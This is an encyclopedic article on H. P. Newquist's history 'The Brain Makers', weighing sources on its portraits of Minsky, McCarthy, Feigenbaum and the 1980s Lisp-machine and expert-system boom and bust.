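# H. P. Newquist's Portraits of AI Pioneers in "The Brain Makers"

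## The book, its author and the AI business of the 1980s

*The Brain Makers* is a history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the American business journalist H. P. Newquist published in 1994. It goes back to the mechanical men of ancient myth, but its main subject is the industry that sprang up in the United States around 1980 to sell AI to corporations and the government, and had mostly collapsed by the time the book appeared. Newquist tells the story through people, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959; Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who helped start two of the best-known companies; and the programmers and managers behind several others. Each portrait describes the person's character, his part in the business and his public claims about thinking machines.

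### The book and its editions

Sams Publishing of Indianapolis published the first edition, a 488-page hardback subtitled "Genius, Ego, and Greed in the Quest for Machines that Think". Eve Phillips (1999) cites the book by page in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, so her footnotes give a fair idea of its layout. The founding of the academic field in the 1950s and of its first laboratories falls within pages 45 to 75. The first big wave of companies starts at about page 219, and she is still citing company news at page 442, so roughly the second half is business history. Jorn Barger, in the 1994 Usenet thread *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist*, thought this emphasis would justify the title "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble".

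The book seems to have existed only in print for two decades. Google Books' record of the 1994 edition still showed no ebook in May 2016. Newquist reissued *The Brain Makers* as an ebook on 12 December 2018 through The Relayer Group, a company he directs. The new description keeps the genius, ego and greed but adds that "everything changed in 2015", when AI "came roaring back" as a technology both fascinating and feared. Other accounts date the start of the revival about three years earlier. Barnes & Noble lists the ebook as free and dates it 26 February 2021. Apple's store gives its length as 861 pages, so page references to the 1994 printing don't help in finding a passage in the ebook.

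### A reporter who followed the companies

Newquist came to the subject as a trade journalist and industry analyst. From 1984 he edited the newsletter AI Trends, and he wrote columns for Computerworld, a newspaper for corporate computing departments, and for the magazine AI Expert. In 1987 he chaired two industry conferences. His own page about AI accurately describes his beat as "the business of AI". It also claims that he has written more about AI than anyone else on the planet. The makers of the documentary *AI Decoded*, who bill him as "The Dean of AI", repeat that claim in the same words, but nobody seems to have checked it.

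As an analyst who covered companies, Newquist would have come across professors mainly as founders, conference speakers or names in a prospectus, and much less as teachers or scientists. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who reviewed the book in *The Great 1980s AI Bubble* (1994), complained that laboratories were not on Newquist's beat. But Newquist was there at the time, writing about these firms before anyone knew which of them would fail.

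Newquist still works on the subject as curator of a touring exhibition, "Artificial Intelligence: Your Mind & The Machine", which opened in Florida in September 2019. The Cranbrook Institute of Science in Michigan is showing it until 9 May 2027. In *AI Uncovered at the Cranbrook Institute of Science*, Erica Hobbs (2026) found the exhibition wordy and a little hard to navigate, but a good starting point. She thought its main lesson was that AI depends on what people have fed into it and does not think independently.

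Newquist takes this view too. In 2019 he told the Orlando Science Center that AI is mathematics, with "no ability to think, no awareness, no consciousness". In 2021 he was more open about the future, telling the science museum Discovery Place that "no one knows" whether AI can ever become as smart as humans. In early 2025 he told East Idaho News, in *New Museum of Idaho exhibit highlights history and evolution of AI*, that AI companies would not regulate themselves because "there's too much money at stake". He dislikes government intervention but wanted some guardrails. Someone with these views would probably be hard on people who promised thinking machines and sold shares in them, but he gave these interviews at least 25 years after he wrote the book, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 1994.

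### What the companies sold

Most of the firms in the book sold expert systems, or the tools and computers for building them. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, such as diagnosis or configuring equipment. Phillips describes the usual parts as a store of facts, a set of rules, and a way for the user to enter the details of the case. Her example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. One of its rules is roughly that if a patient with serious burns has meningitis that may be bacterial, and no organisms showed up in the stained culture, then there is some evidence for a particular bacterium. The program chains such rules together until it reaches a recommendation.

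A company could sell either a finished system for one purpose or a shell, which contained the reasoning part without the knowledge. With a shell, the customer had to find the experts, question them and write the rules. This was much harder than the salesmen admitted, and many customers never managed it without hired help.

McCarthy created the programming language Lisp in 1958, and most early American AI researchers wrote their programs in it. A Lisp programmer can treat a program as data for another program to work on, and can try out a half-formed idea quickly. But large Lisp programs ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s and strained their memory. So Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight, two researchers at MIT's AI laboratory, set out to build a Lisp machine, a computer designed to run the language fast. They had a prototype by 1974 and a second version in 1976. The machines that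 later went on sale also had a mouse, windows and a graphical display, when many programmers still used text-only terminals.

Lisp machines were expensive. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), which Greenblatt helped found, sold about a dozen in its first year at $100,000 each. Phillips explains that a specialised computer sells only while it is clearly faster than general-purpose machines at its one job, and that the makers of general-purpose machines have far more money to spend on catching up.

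An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The phrase, modelled on "nuclear winter", dates from a 1984 panel discussion at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Researchers there warned businesspeople, near the height of the boom, that disappointment could follow the enthusiasm. The winter they warned of began about 1987.

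### Boom and bust, 1980 to 1993

In 1980 two rival groups from the MIT laboratory started companies to sell the same machine. Greenblatt's group formed LMI, and the other group formed Symbolics, led by Russell Noftsker, the laboratory's former administrator. On the West Coast, Feigenbaum and colleagues started IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) in 1980 and Teknowledge in 1981. Both companies came to depend on expert systems for their business.

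Fear of Japan helped all of them. In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and American promoters of AI presented it as a threat. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with a Strategic Computing Initiative worth $600 million over five years, according to Barger's synopsis. Barger also says that corporations invested about $50 million in AI startups between 1984 and 1986, and that AI entered the financial spotlight at the 1984 AAAI conference in Austin. AAAI was a scholarly society that had held its first conference only four years before, but its yearly meeting had become a trade show.

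Stock market investors also put money into AI companies. IntelliGenetics raised $9 million in a public offering in December 1983, and Symbolics went public in November 1984. Teknowledge sold shares in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised operating earnings, according to Phillips, and IntelliCorp traded that year at about 50 times its projected earnings.

By then the market was already changing. According to Barger's entries for 1985, General Motors and Campbell's Soup discovered that expert systems did not need Lisp machines. At the end of that year Teknowledge dropped Lisp for C, a language that ordinary corporate programmers knew. In 1986 a small firm offered an expert-system shell for personal computers at $99, whereas Teknowledge's cheaper product had come out at $12,000. The hardware market then collapsed, and LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Phillips writes that the price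 of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, by which time almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. DARPA was also cutting its research spending, and several of the firms had depended on government customers.

Barger puts the AI business's peak revenues at $1 billion, in 1988, a year after the date he gives for the onset of the AI winter. Revenues probably peaked after the winter began because it affected the makers of Lisp machines before other companies. IntelliCorp, a software firm, still made a profit in 1989.

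The billion-dollar figure is less certain than the date, and is best read as an upper estimate that depends on what one counts as AI. Phillips found that reputable magazines printed very different totals for the same year. In one place she puts actual revenues at about $400 million, whereas forecasts for 1990 had ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. The parts of the market she can measure separately are small. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, and dedicated Lisp machines brought in $200 million in 1986, 58% of which went to Symbolics.

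The industry wound down slowly. Barger compares the 1990 AAAI conference to a wake. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the machines Americans had feared, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993. In 1999 Phillips could still trace the four leading expert-system firms of 1986, including IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, either as companies or as parts of larger ones, but most no longer called what they sold artificial intelligence.

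### "Man is the real story"

The jacket of Newquist's *The Brain Makers* emphasizes people, though most explanations of the collapse could rely on cheap computers. It says that in the story of man and machines, "man is the real story". It contrasts "plenty of outsized egos" with the "relative normalcy" of those who worked tirelessly to make AI a reality. It also describes people whom every other respectable employer in computing had thrown out, working beside barely grown geniuses who preferred computers to the opposite sex, and people "with no pretensions of greatness" who made remarkable breakthroughs.

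The book's stated plan is to contrast vanity with quiet competence, but the jacket names nobody on either side. The quietly competent might include the engineers who built systems for approving credit-card purchases, since the jacket praises AI already at work unseen and gives this as its first example. American Express had such a system, the Authorizer's Assistant. Phillips, citing the book, says that Inference, a California firm with no strong ties to the famous laboratories, took six months to write the system's first prototype, which had 520 rules. This does not establish whether Newquist makes heroes of Inference's engineers.

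John Nagle, who opened the Usenet thread on 16 April 1994, called the book a fun read and an exposé in which the major players are "generally, trashed". Phillips, another early reader, was friendlier. She credited Newquist with a close look at the personalities but thought he did not analyse very deeply why things happened as they did. Her criticism applies to the book's basic method, since showing that a founder was vain does not show that his vanity sank the company. The description of the 2018 edition gives a different cause for the crash, which is that thinking machines "proved to be more than researchers could accomplish".

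### Where to check the portraits

The jacket is good evidence only of how Newquist and his publisher wanted people to read the book. Establishing what he wrote about anyone requires reading the book itself.

The best outline of the contents is Barger's synopsis, which he posted to the thread on 22 April 1994. It is a timeline of about ninety entries from 1953 to 1993, nearly half of them from 1983 to 1988. Barger wrote it within days of the book's release and had no obvious stake in anyone's reputation. But entries are seldom longer than a line, and readers cannot tell his jokes from Newquist's. Either man could have written, for example, that AI firms found their sales and marketing people "seriously clueless". Barger also dates Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* to 1969, a year late, and says the software firm Gold Hill closed in 1990, though Phillips found it in business nine years later. Subjects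 missing from the timeline may still be in the book. The synopsis omits Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, but when another member of the group asked whether Newquist had ignored them, Barger answered that he had not.

Phillips is the most useful of the later authors. She interviewed Newquist by telephone in January 1999, spoke to Feigenbaum the day before, and heard from Minsky by email. Her account is independent of Newquist's only where she relies on newspapers of the time or her own interviews, since her footnotes to *The Brain Makers* mark places where she is passing on his account. Her supervisor, Patrick Winston, had run the MIT laboratory after Minsky, so she was fairly close to the story. On at least one point, she and Barger drew different versions of events from Newquist's book. In Barger's timeline, Symbolics fires Noftsker and its president, Brian Sear,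 in 1988. In Phillips's account, the two men take a quarrel over strategy to the board and decide to resign. The difference is a large one for a portrait, and checking Newquist's own page is the only way to tell which of them read him correctly.

The reviews are less substantial than the list of names on Newquist's website suggests. Moravec, an academic who resented the book's treatment of academics, seriously disputes it in his review. The lines from Omni and The Washington Times are praise that Newquist selected. The sentence he quotes from The Boston Globe is nearly identical to the headline of its 15 June 1994 piece, which credited an industry observer with giving AI's "days of glory an official record", except that it names him. It describes the kind of book he had written but doesn't address whether the portraits are fair.

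## Minsky and McCarthy: the academic founders

Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy appear mostly in the first half of *The Brain Makers*, before there was an AI business. In Barger's synopsis, McCarthy's name last appears under 1962 and Minsky's under 1973, two years before the first entry about founding a company to sell AI. The later chapters may well say more about both, but in outline they are the scientists who produced the language, the laboratory and many of the people that the companies later used.

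### From a summer job to two laboratories

Barger's entries on Minsky and McCarthy start in 1953, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave them summer jobs at Bell Labs. Historians usually treat a 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, paid for by the Rockefeller Foundation, as the start of the field. Barger calls it "M&M's AI conference", which is unfair to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Winston (2016), in *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)*, ranks them with Minsky and McCarthy as the four founders of AI. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, acknowledged that by 1956 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had a program that could prove almost all of Russell and Whitehead's theorems in propositional logic.

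Minsky and McCarthy both joined the MIT faculty in 1957. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, quotes a story about the laboratory's origin from Joel Moses, one of Minsky's graduate students. In his account, the two men met the director of MIT's electronics laboratory in a corridor and asked him to fund a group on artificial intelligence. He asked how much they needed, they said $50,000, and he agreed.

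Minsky and McCarthy started a research group in 1959. In 1963 it joined Project MAC, which brought together MIT's computer researchers, and received about a third of the money that ARPA (now DARPA) gave the project. The $2 million that Barger says ARPA gave the "MIT AI Lab" that year may therefore have been the grant for the whole project. The group left Project MAC in 1970, and MIT's provost, Wiesner (1971), announced the new laboratory the following January. Its co-directors were Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, who had arrived soon after McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962.

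Barger leaves out time-sharing, McCarthy's other large contribution at MIT. Programmers in the 1950s handed in punched cards and came back later for the results, so finding one mistake could take a day. In a 1959 memo, McCarthy proposed that a large computer should serve several people at terminals, switching between them quickly enough for each to correct a program while using it. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), he discusses this work first, then Stanford and AI.

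### "Perceptrons" and the money for neural networks

In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, which Barger says "kills funding for neural net research". The perceptron was a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights whenever its output is wrong.

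Minsky and Papert proved that some problems are beyond such machines however long they train. The usual textbook example has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the machine should answer yes only when exactly one is 1. The weights are *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. Either input alone must produce a yes, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves this problem, but researchers in 1969 had no good way to train such a layer.

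Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites the standard AI textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig blame *Perceptrons* for the loss of nearly all funding for neural networks. Minsky complained that Rosenblatt's followers had mistaken a piece of mathematics for "a political attack on their work". In 1951 he had built a neural network from about 400 vacuum tubes that could imitate a rat learning its way through a maze. It failed on some problems, and enlarging it sometimes made it worse, so he looked for other methods. He therefore had technical reasons to doubt neural networks, although he was also competing with Rosenblatt's followers for support.

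"Kills" is probably too strong. Barger uses the same verb for the end of funding for machine translation in 1966 and for British AI in 1973, so it may be his shorthand rather than Newquist's judgment. He also says DARPA cancelled robotics work at Stanford in 1972 and speech research in 1976, though no book like *Perceptrons* had attacked either field. Congress had by then told the agency to favour research with a direct military purpose. *Perceptrons* most likely hastened a decline that tighter budgets would have caused anyway.

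### The handover at MIT

Barger's entry for 1973 reads: "LOGO funding scandal: Minsky & Papert turn MIT lab over to Winston". Logo is a programming language for children. According to *History of Logo*, Papert and three colleagues invented it in 1966 at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman and modeled it on Lisp. Barger does not explain what the scandal was, who was involved or whether it caused the handover.

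Russell Noftsker of Symbolics, who had managed the laboratory under Minsky, gave a less dramatic account. In *User:Russell Noftsker*, an autobiographical page dated April 2007, he wrote that in 1973 Minsky and Papert "decided to pass the baton" to Patrick Winston, a former doctoral student of Minsky's, but he gave no reason for their decision. Winston then asked Noftsker to hand over his job as manager. Noftsker therefore had some reason to resent the change, but he described it without complaint.

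Winston gave his own version in a talk at MIT in February 2019, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston ’65, SM ’67, PhD ’70* (2019). He said of his appointment as director that there was "controversy about how that came to be". Some people said that he had arranged a coup, and others that someone had tricked him into taking the job. He had finished his doctorate only two years before the appointment. Chiou and colleagues write that Minsky and Papert were only too happy to give up the directorship, having "neither the talent nor the interest in management". That phrase comes from an interview with Winston, so their history relies largely on him on this point.

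The year is also uncertain. According to MIT Technology Review, Winston became director in 1972, and MIT's *Marvin Minsky* page gives 1970–1972 for Minsky's term. Noftsker agrees with Barger on 1973, but he may have taken the date from Newquist's book, which he had read, since he corrects its mistake about one of his early jobs. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) shows that the two were still seeking money for the laboratory's research in June 1973, whoever was director by then.

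The laboratory did seek money to teach children. Wiesner wrote in 1971 that it wanted broader support for its elementary education project, and Daily Papert's *MIT Logo Memo Archive* (2021) lists a proposal to the National Science Foundation among the Logo papers. Laboratories routinely write such proposals, and these are not evidence that anyone misused funds or that Minsky and Papert lost their posts because of Logo. Only Barger's line supports the word "scandal". The other accounts support a more ordinary explanation, that the two men disliked administration and passed it to a younger colleague in 1972 or 1973.

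### What the founders gave the business

Minsky co-founded Logo Computer Systems and Thinking Machines. In 1986, Thinking Machines introduced the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors working at once. Barger's synopsis lists the machine without mentioning Minsky, so it is unclear how much attention Newquist gave to Minsky's role in the company.

Minsky was sceptical of expert systems, the industry's main product. He complained that each could do only one specialised job and that none had common sense. In 1984, the year an AAAI panel warned of an AI winter, *Fortune* reported a similar view from Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale, according to Muehlhauser. They held that the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

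Minsky probably did more for the business by hiring people than by founding companies. He let students play with expensive computers and put the good ones on the payroll. Gerald Sussman, then an undergraduate, was writing a program to learn tic-tac-toe when Minsky, a bald man, walked up. Sussman expected him to throw him out, but Minsky asked what he was doing and offered to pay him for it. Minsky also protected his programmers. MIT did not allow drinking, and when an administrator found beer cans in the rubbish, Minsky told him with a straight face that they were microwave antennas. Chiou and colleagues heard both stories from people who worked in the laboratory. Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight, who built the Lisp machine, had joined as undergraduates, and by Noftsker's count twelve of Symbolics' founders came from the laboratory.

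McCarthy founded none of the companies in Barger's timeline, but he created Lisp, which he designed so that a program could work through a list of formal sentences and draw conclusions from them. Symbolics licensed the Lisp machine technology from MIT almost twenty years after McCarthy had left MIT. The Lisp machine also went against his other invention, time-sharing, because it gave one programmer a whole computer. Knight called time-sharing an apology for the fact that programmers could not each have a computer.

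### McCarthy's Stanford and Newell's Carnegie Mellon

Hans Moravec thought the book missed this sort of influence. He wrote that Newquist learned about Stanford through Edward Feigenbaum's firms, and so McCarthy's laboratory in the 1970s became "a nonentity" in the book. By Moravec's account, the laboratory set off a robot boom five years before the AI boom. Young companies sold small assembly robots and vision systems for factories, and failed just as robots were becoming essential to manufacturing. If he is right, Newquist missed an earlier bubble that would have made a good comparison with the AI bubble he described.

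The synopsis partly supports Moravec. Its one entry about robots at Stanford concerns Shakey, which belonged to the separate Stanford Research Institute. According to another entry, Feigenbaum took over McCarthy's laboratory in 1965, only two years after it was founded. That is almost certainly wrong, because Moravec still calls it McCarthy's in the 1970s. The mistake could be Barger's, but if it is Newquist's, then in his book McCarthy loses the laboratory before it has done most of its work.

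Moravec also complained that the book dismisses Newell's "world-leading, but unmarketed" research on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Barger says that Newquist does not ignore Newell, but both can be right, since a writer can mention someone and still dismiss him. In *An Interview with Allen Newell*, which Norberg (1991) conducted over three days, Newell talked about research funding and building a computer science department, which would have given a business reporter little to use.

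Moravec was hardly neutral, since he had been McCarthy's doctoral student, worked at Newell's university, and specialized in robots. He also knew the Stanford laboratory firsthand. Regardless of his loyalties, anyone with a copy of the book can check whether the laboratory is missing from it.

### Forecasts of thinking machines

Newquist describes the founders' optimism on page 69, in one of the few passages of the book that another writer, Muehlhauser, has quoted. Newquist says a question began to trouble the earliest researchers: if nobody knows how humans think, "how can we get a machine to think like a human?" Most of them, he says, expected to overcome the problem "within a matter of years". He names nobody in the passage. His description fits the founders who made public predictions, but "most" goes further than the evidence, because Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early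 publications gave no timetable. Muehlhauser also counts Newquist among the historians who thought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, was right on many points but sometimes overstated his case and was unhelpful in tone.

In 1961 Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". At a panel discussion that year, he thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as the 704. At the same panel, McCarthy told the Bell Labs research director John Pierce that his picture of computing was static. Pierce was unmoved and asked how long he would have to wait. In 1967 Minsky wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within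 a generation".

The prediction most often held against Minsky comes from Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, which quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and within months of starting to educate itself it would reach genius level. Other researchers Darrach asked thought this somewhat wishful and suggested 15 years.

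Minsky denied it at once in a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser collected good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described watching the robot roll down a corridor to find a block, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Still, some of the other remarks Darrach attributed to Minsky sound like him. Darrach quotes him calling the brain a computer "made out of meat", and *Machinery of the Mind*, an account of AI research in the 1980s, also attributes the phrase "meat machine" to him, though its source could be *Life*. Perhaps Darrach exaggerated a real conversation. Either way, the 1967 forecast is much better evidence of what Minsky believed.

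McCarthy's position is harder to establish. In 1977 he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. Minsky later said that he had shared this "realism" in 1970, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. McCarthy may also have been less cautious at first. Moravec wrote in a 1988 book that McCarthy, his teacher, had founded the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

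Neither Barger's synopsis nor Moravec's review mentions any of these forecasts, and Muehlhauser, who read Newquist, relied on other histories for the *Life* affair. It is therefore unclear whether the book uses any of the forecasts, including the famous one.

The founders' dates were wrong by decades. If *Life* quoted Minsky correctly, his machine was due by 1978, and a generation from 1967 ended in the 1990s. As of December 2026, AI systems can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They do not yet outdo the best people at everything, and greasing a car also takes a capable robot. But the missed dates never showed that the goal was impossible. The systems that have come closest are neural networks, the approach whose funding *Perceptrons* is supposed to have ended.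 McCarthy's forecast is not very informative, because it cannot be proved wrong before 2477.

### Another journalist's Minsky

The science journalist John Horgan spent a day with Minsky at MIT in May 1993, less than a year before Newquist's book came out. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) revises the profile he first published in *The End of Science*. Colleagues had warned Horgan not to ask too bluntly about AI's falling fortunes. A former associate begged him not to print any of Minsky's outrageous remarks unless Minsky had made them three times.

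Minsky shows plenty of ego in the profile. He called consciousness a "trivial" problem that he had already solved, and ranked Freud's theories of the mind as the best after his own. He no longer considered the laboratory he had founded a serious research institution. But Horgan also watched him fence with a colleague, using pliers as swords, and comfort a heavily pregnant student who was to defend her thesis the next day. Horgan decided that there were "many Minskys", and saw him as a romantic who cared more about the search than the answer.

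Horgan's profile of Minsky covers the genius and ego in Newquist's subtitle but not the greed, and it doesn't mention Thinking Machines or Logo Computer Systems. Minsky used "the investment principle" to mean people's habit of sticking with what they already do well, which he blamed for AI's lack of progress. Moravec's review suggests that Newquist was readier than Horgan to sneer at academics, but neither Moravec nor Barger reports what Newquist wrote about Minsky's character. Horgan spent only one day with Minsky and revised the text after AI had revived, so it is not purely a record of 1993.

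Minsky expected machines to surpass people as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist, the insult in Horgan's title. Horgan looked for signs of irony in Minsky's face and found none. In the profile, Minsky expects such machines "soon", but the word comes from Horgan's paraphrase, not a quotation from Minsky.

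## Feigenbaum and Schank: professors who sold AI

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and Roger Schank of Yale both went into business while they were still professors. Barger's synopsis names Feigenbaum in four entries, two about his research in 1965, one about a company in 1981 and one about a book in 1983. Businesses listened to him because of the work he did between 1965 and 1981, most of which the synopsis skips. He described that work to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007).

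### DENDRAL and the power of knowledge

Feigenbaum studied under Herbert Simon in Pittsburgh. In January 1956 Simon told a class of six students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. When they asked what he meant by a machine, he gave them the manual for an IBM computer, and Feigenbaum read it all night. His doctoral program modelled how people learn words, but he lost interest in making it match psychologists' data. He wanted "really smart machines" and thought Newell's puzzles were too small a step towards them. So he looked for a problem that involved induction (forming a theory from evidence) and decided to study scientists because they do this for a living.

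Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, had such a problem. His laboratory was working on an instrument that would look for signs of life on Mars using a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the pieces. Someone then had to work out the original molecule from those measurements. Feigenbaum moved from Berkeley to Stanford on 1 January 1965, and he and Lederberg started the DENDRAL project.

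DENDRAL starts with a molecule's chemical formula and its spectrum, a record of the pieces the molecule breaks into. Lederberg's algorithm generates every possible way of connecting the atoms, without repeats. One small amino acid had about 32 possible structures, but the number grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. The program therefore uses chemical knowledge to cut the list. For example, two oxygen atoms bonded together make a peroxide, which is too unstable to be the answer, so the program discards the whole branch of structures containing that bond. It then predicts the spectrum each remaining candidate would produce, compares it with the real one, and gives the chemist a short list.

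Much of the knowledge came from Carl Djerassi, the chemist behind the contraceptive pill. Feigenbaum's group deliberately showed him poor results. When he called them stupid, they asked what he knew about mass spectrometry that they didn't. From 1966 to 1968 they kept adding such knowledge while hardly changing the search method, and the answers kept improving. Feigenbaum concluded in a 1968 paper that "in the knowledge lies the power".

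He knew that one chemistry program could not establish this for every field, so his group tried others, including medicine with MYCIN. The hardest was a classified project to identify Soviet submarines from underwater sound. DENDRAL's method failed there because nobody could list the possible answers in advance. The group instead adapted a method from a speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon, which reasoned upwards from the signal and downwards from what analysts expected. By Feigenbaum's account, it worked remarkably well. But his slogan leaves out the importance of the reasoning method, since the extra knowledge was of little use until the program had a better way to reason with it.

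Barger's synopsis puts Feigenbaum in charge of McCarthy's laboratory in 1965, probably by confusing it with the university's computer centre, which he took over that summer and ran until about the end of 1968. The mistake can be traced to the synopsis but not to the book. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Feigenbaum, Edward oral history, interviewed by Donald Knuth* also lists him as director of the Computer Center. He was only a user of McCarthy's laboratory. DENDRAL ran on its computer until the machine became too crowded, partly because a composer was using it to invent a new kind of electronic music.

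### IntelliGenetics becomes IntelliCorp

Feigenbaum's first company, IntelliGenetics, grew out of DNA analysis tools that had drawn too many users to a Stanford computer. In the 1970s his group was writing a program to plan genetics experiments. To keep the biologists interested, the group also gave them simpler tools that searched DNA sequences for patterns. Outsiders showed no interest in the planner, but about 300 of them were soon connecting to Stanford's computer to use the tools. In 1980, while chairman of Stanford's computer science department, Feigenbaum formed the company to sell this service. His cofounders were two biologists and Peter Friedland, who had written his doctoral thesis on the planner.

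Friedland and Feigenbaum told the rest of the story at a reunion of expert-systems pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). They asked an investor for $1 million, were told this was far too little, and got $2 million. They moved into a former pornographic cinema in Palo Alto. Until about 1983, most of the revenue came from biology software, although academic biologists disliked paying for something the University of Wisconsin gave away. Friedland said investors in the 1983 share offering were mostly buying into biotechnology. He put the proceeds at about $7 million, while Phillips reported $9 million.

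Then corporations became interested in expert systems, and IntelliGenetics had a package for building them, called KEE (Knowledge Engineering Environment). The company's revenue rose from just over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985, the year it changed its name to IntelliCorp. It raised another $22 million from investors, this time almost entirely on the promise of expert systems, and in 1986 sold 60% of the biology business to the oil company Amoco for $4 million. Revenue peaked at about $20 million a year or two later.

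Nagle listed "the Intellicorp debacle" among the failures that Newquist's book analyses. If Newquist agreed, that seems harsh, because the company was still in business and, according to its founders, lasted until 2001 or 2002. But it went through several chief executives in a few years, and Feigenbaum regretted that nobody had thought of using its cash to enter another line of business.

### Teknowledge

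Teknowledge, which Barger says Feigenbaum founded in 1981, had 20 founders, according to Denny Brown, who joined from Stanford the following January and spoke at the Computer History Museum reunion. The company began by teaching courses that ranged from a one-day briefing for executives to six months of training, which had 24 students at its peak. It then offered S.1, a shell descended from MYCIN, but it earned the most from building custom systems for large companies. Brown recalled revenue of roughly $25 million a year between 1984 and 1986, though he had no papers to confirm this.

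General Motors put $4 million into Teknowledge in 1984, according to Barger. Brown confirmed that General Motors was a backer but didn't know the amounts. Large companies both bought shares in Teknowledge and paid it for work, so the $4 million may not all have been an investment.

General Motors seems to have got something useful in return. Its finance arm lent money to car dealers, and only two of its employees could reliably tell from a dealer's books that fraud or mismanagement was leading to bankruptcy. Teknowledge helped put their knowledge into a program. Just before the program was ready for testing, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the finance arm $8 million. Brown told the Computer History Museum reunion that the team then ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old accounts, and it detected the problem in records from many months before the collapse. Brown is not a neutral witness,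 but the result he described is much better than the word "debacle" suggests.

Teknowledge went public in March 1986, at the very high price Phillips recorded. Late in 1987 it fired the head of its custom-systems group, which earned it the most money. Brown left to join him at a new firm, which Teknowledge then sued. Brown said Teknowledge still had money but didn't know what to do with it. In 1988 ("by 1989", according to Brown) it merged with American Cimflex, a private company that wanted a stock-market listing when investors had little interest in new ones. Cimflex took the majority of the shares. Barger says the merger was "to no avail", but Teknowledge became independent again in the early 1990s, lived mainly on DARPA contracts, and didn't go bankrupt until 2013.

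Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum reunion that bad management and the product itself explained what went wrong. He said AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives, and that at Teknowledge he was rushed into choosing the wrong man, who "just wrecked the company". Of the product, he said, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

The second explanation is more convincing, because a better chief executive would still have faced two problems. The first is awkward for Feigenbaum, who had argued since 1968 that knowledge was the part that mattered, yet both his companies sold software that left the customer to find it. In 1987 the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, gave him a message for Americans: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." The second problem was that Teknowledge's custom systems, which did come with the knowledge, took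 Stanford-trained specialists to build, by Brown's account.

### "The Fifth Generation"

In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, about Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. According to McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the magazine *Reason*, the book's two main points are that knowledge engineering, the craft of putting experts' knowledge into programs, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America was "in deep trouble" unless it organised a systematic effort to compete. So Feigenbaum predicted that Japan would overtake the United States only if Americans failed to respond.

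Barger writes that the book "sounds alarm" and that Feigenbaum appeared on Merv Griffin's popular television talk show. Only Barger mentions this appearance, but it is plausible. Feigenbaum was also the sole guest on an episode of the television series *Computer Chronicles* about AI and the Japanese project. The blogger who wrote *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24* found the subject so dull that he did not recap the episode in detail.

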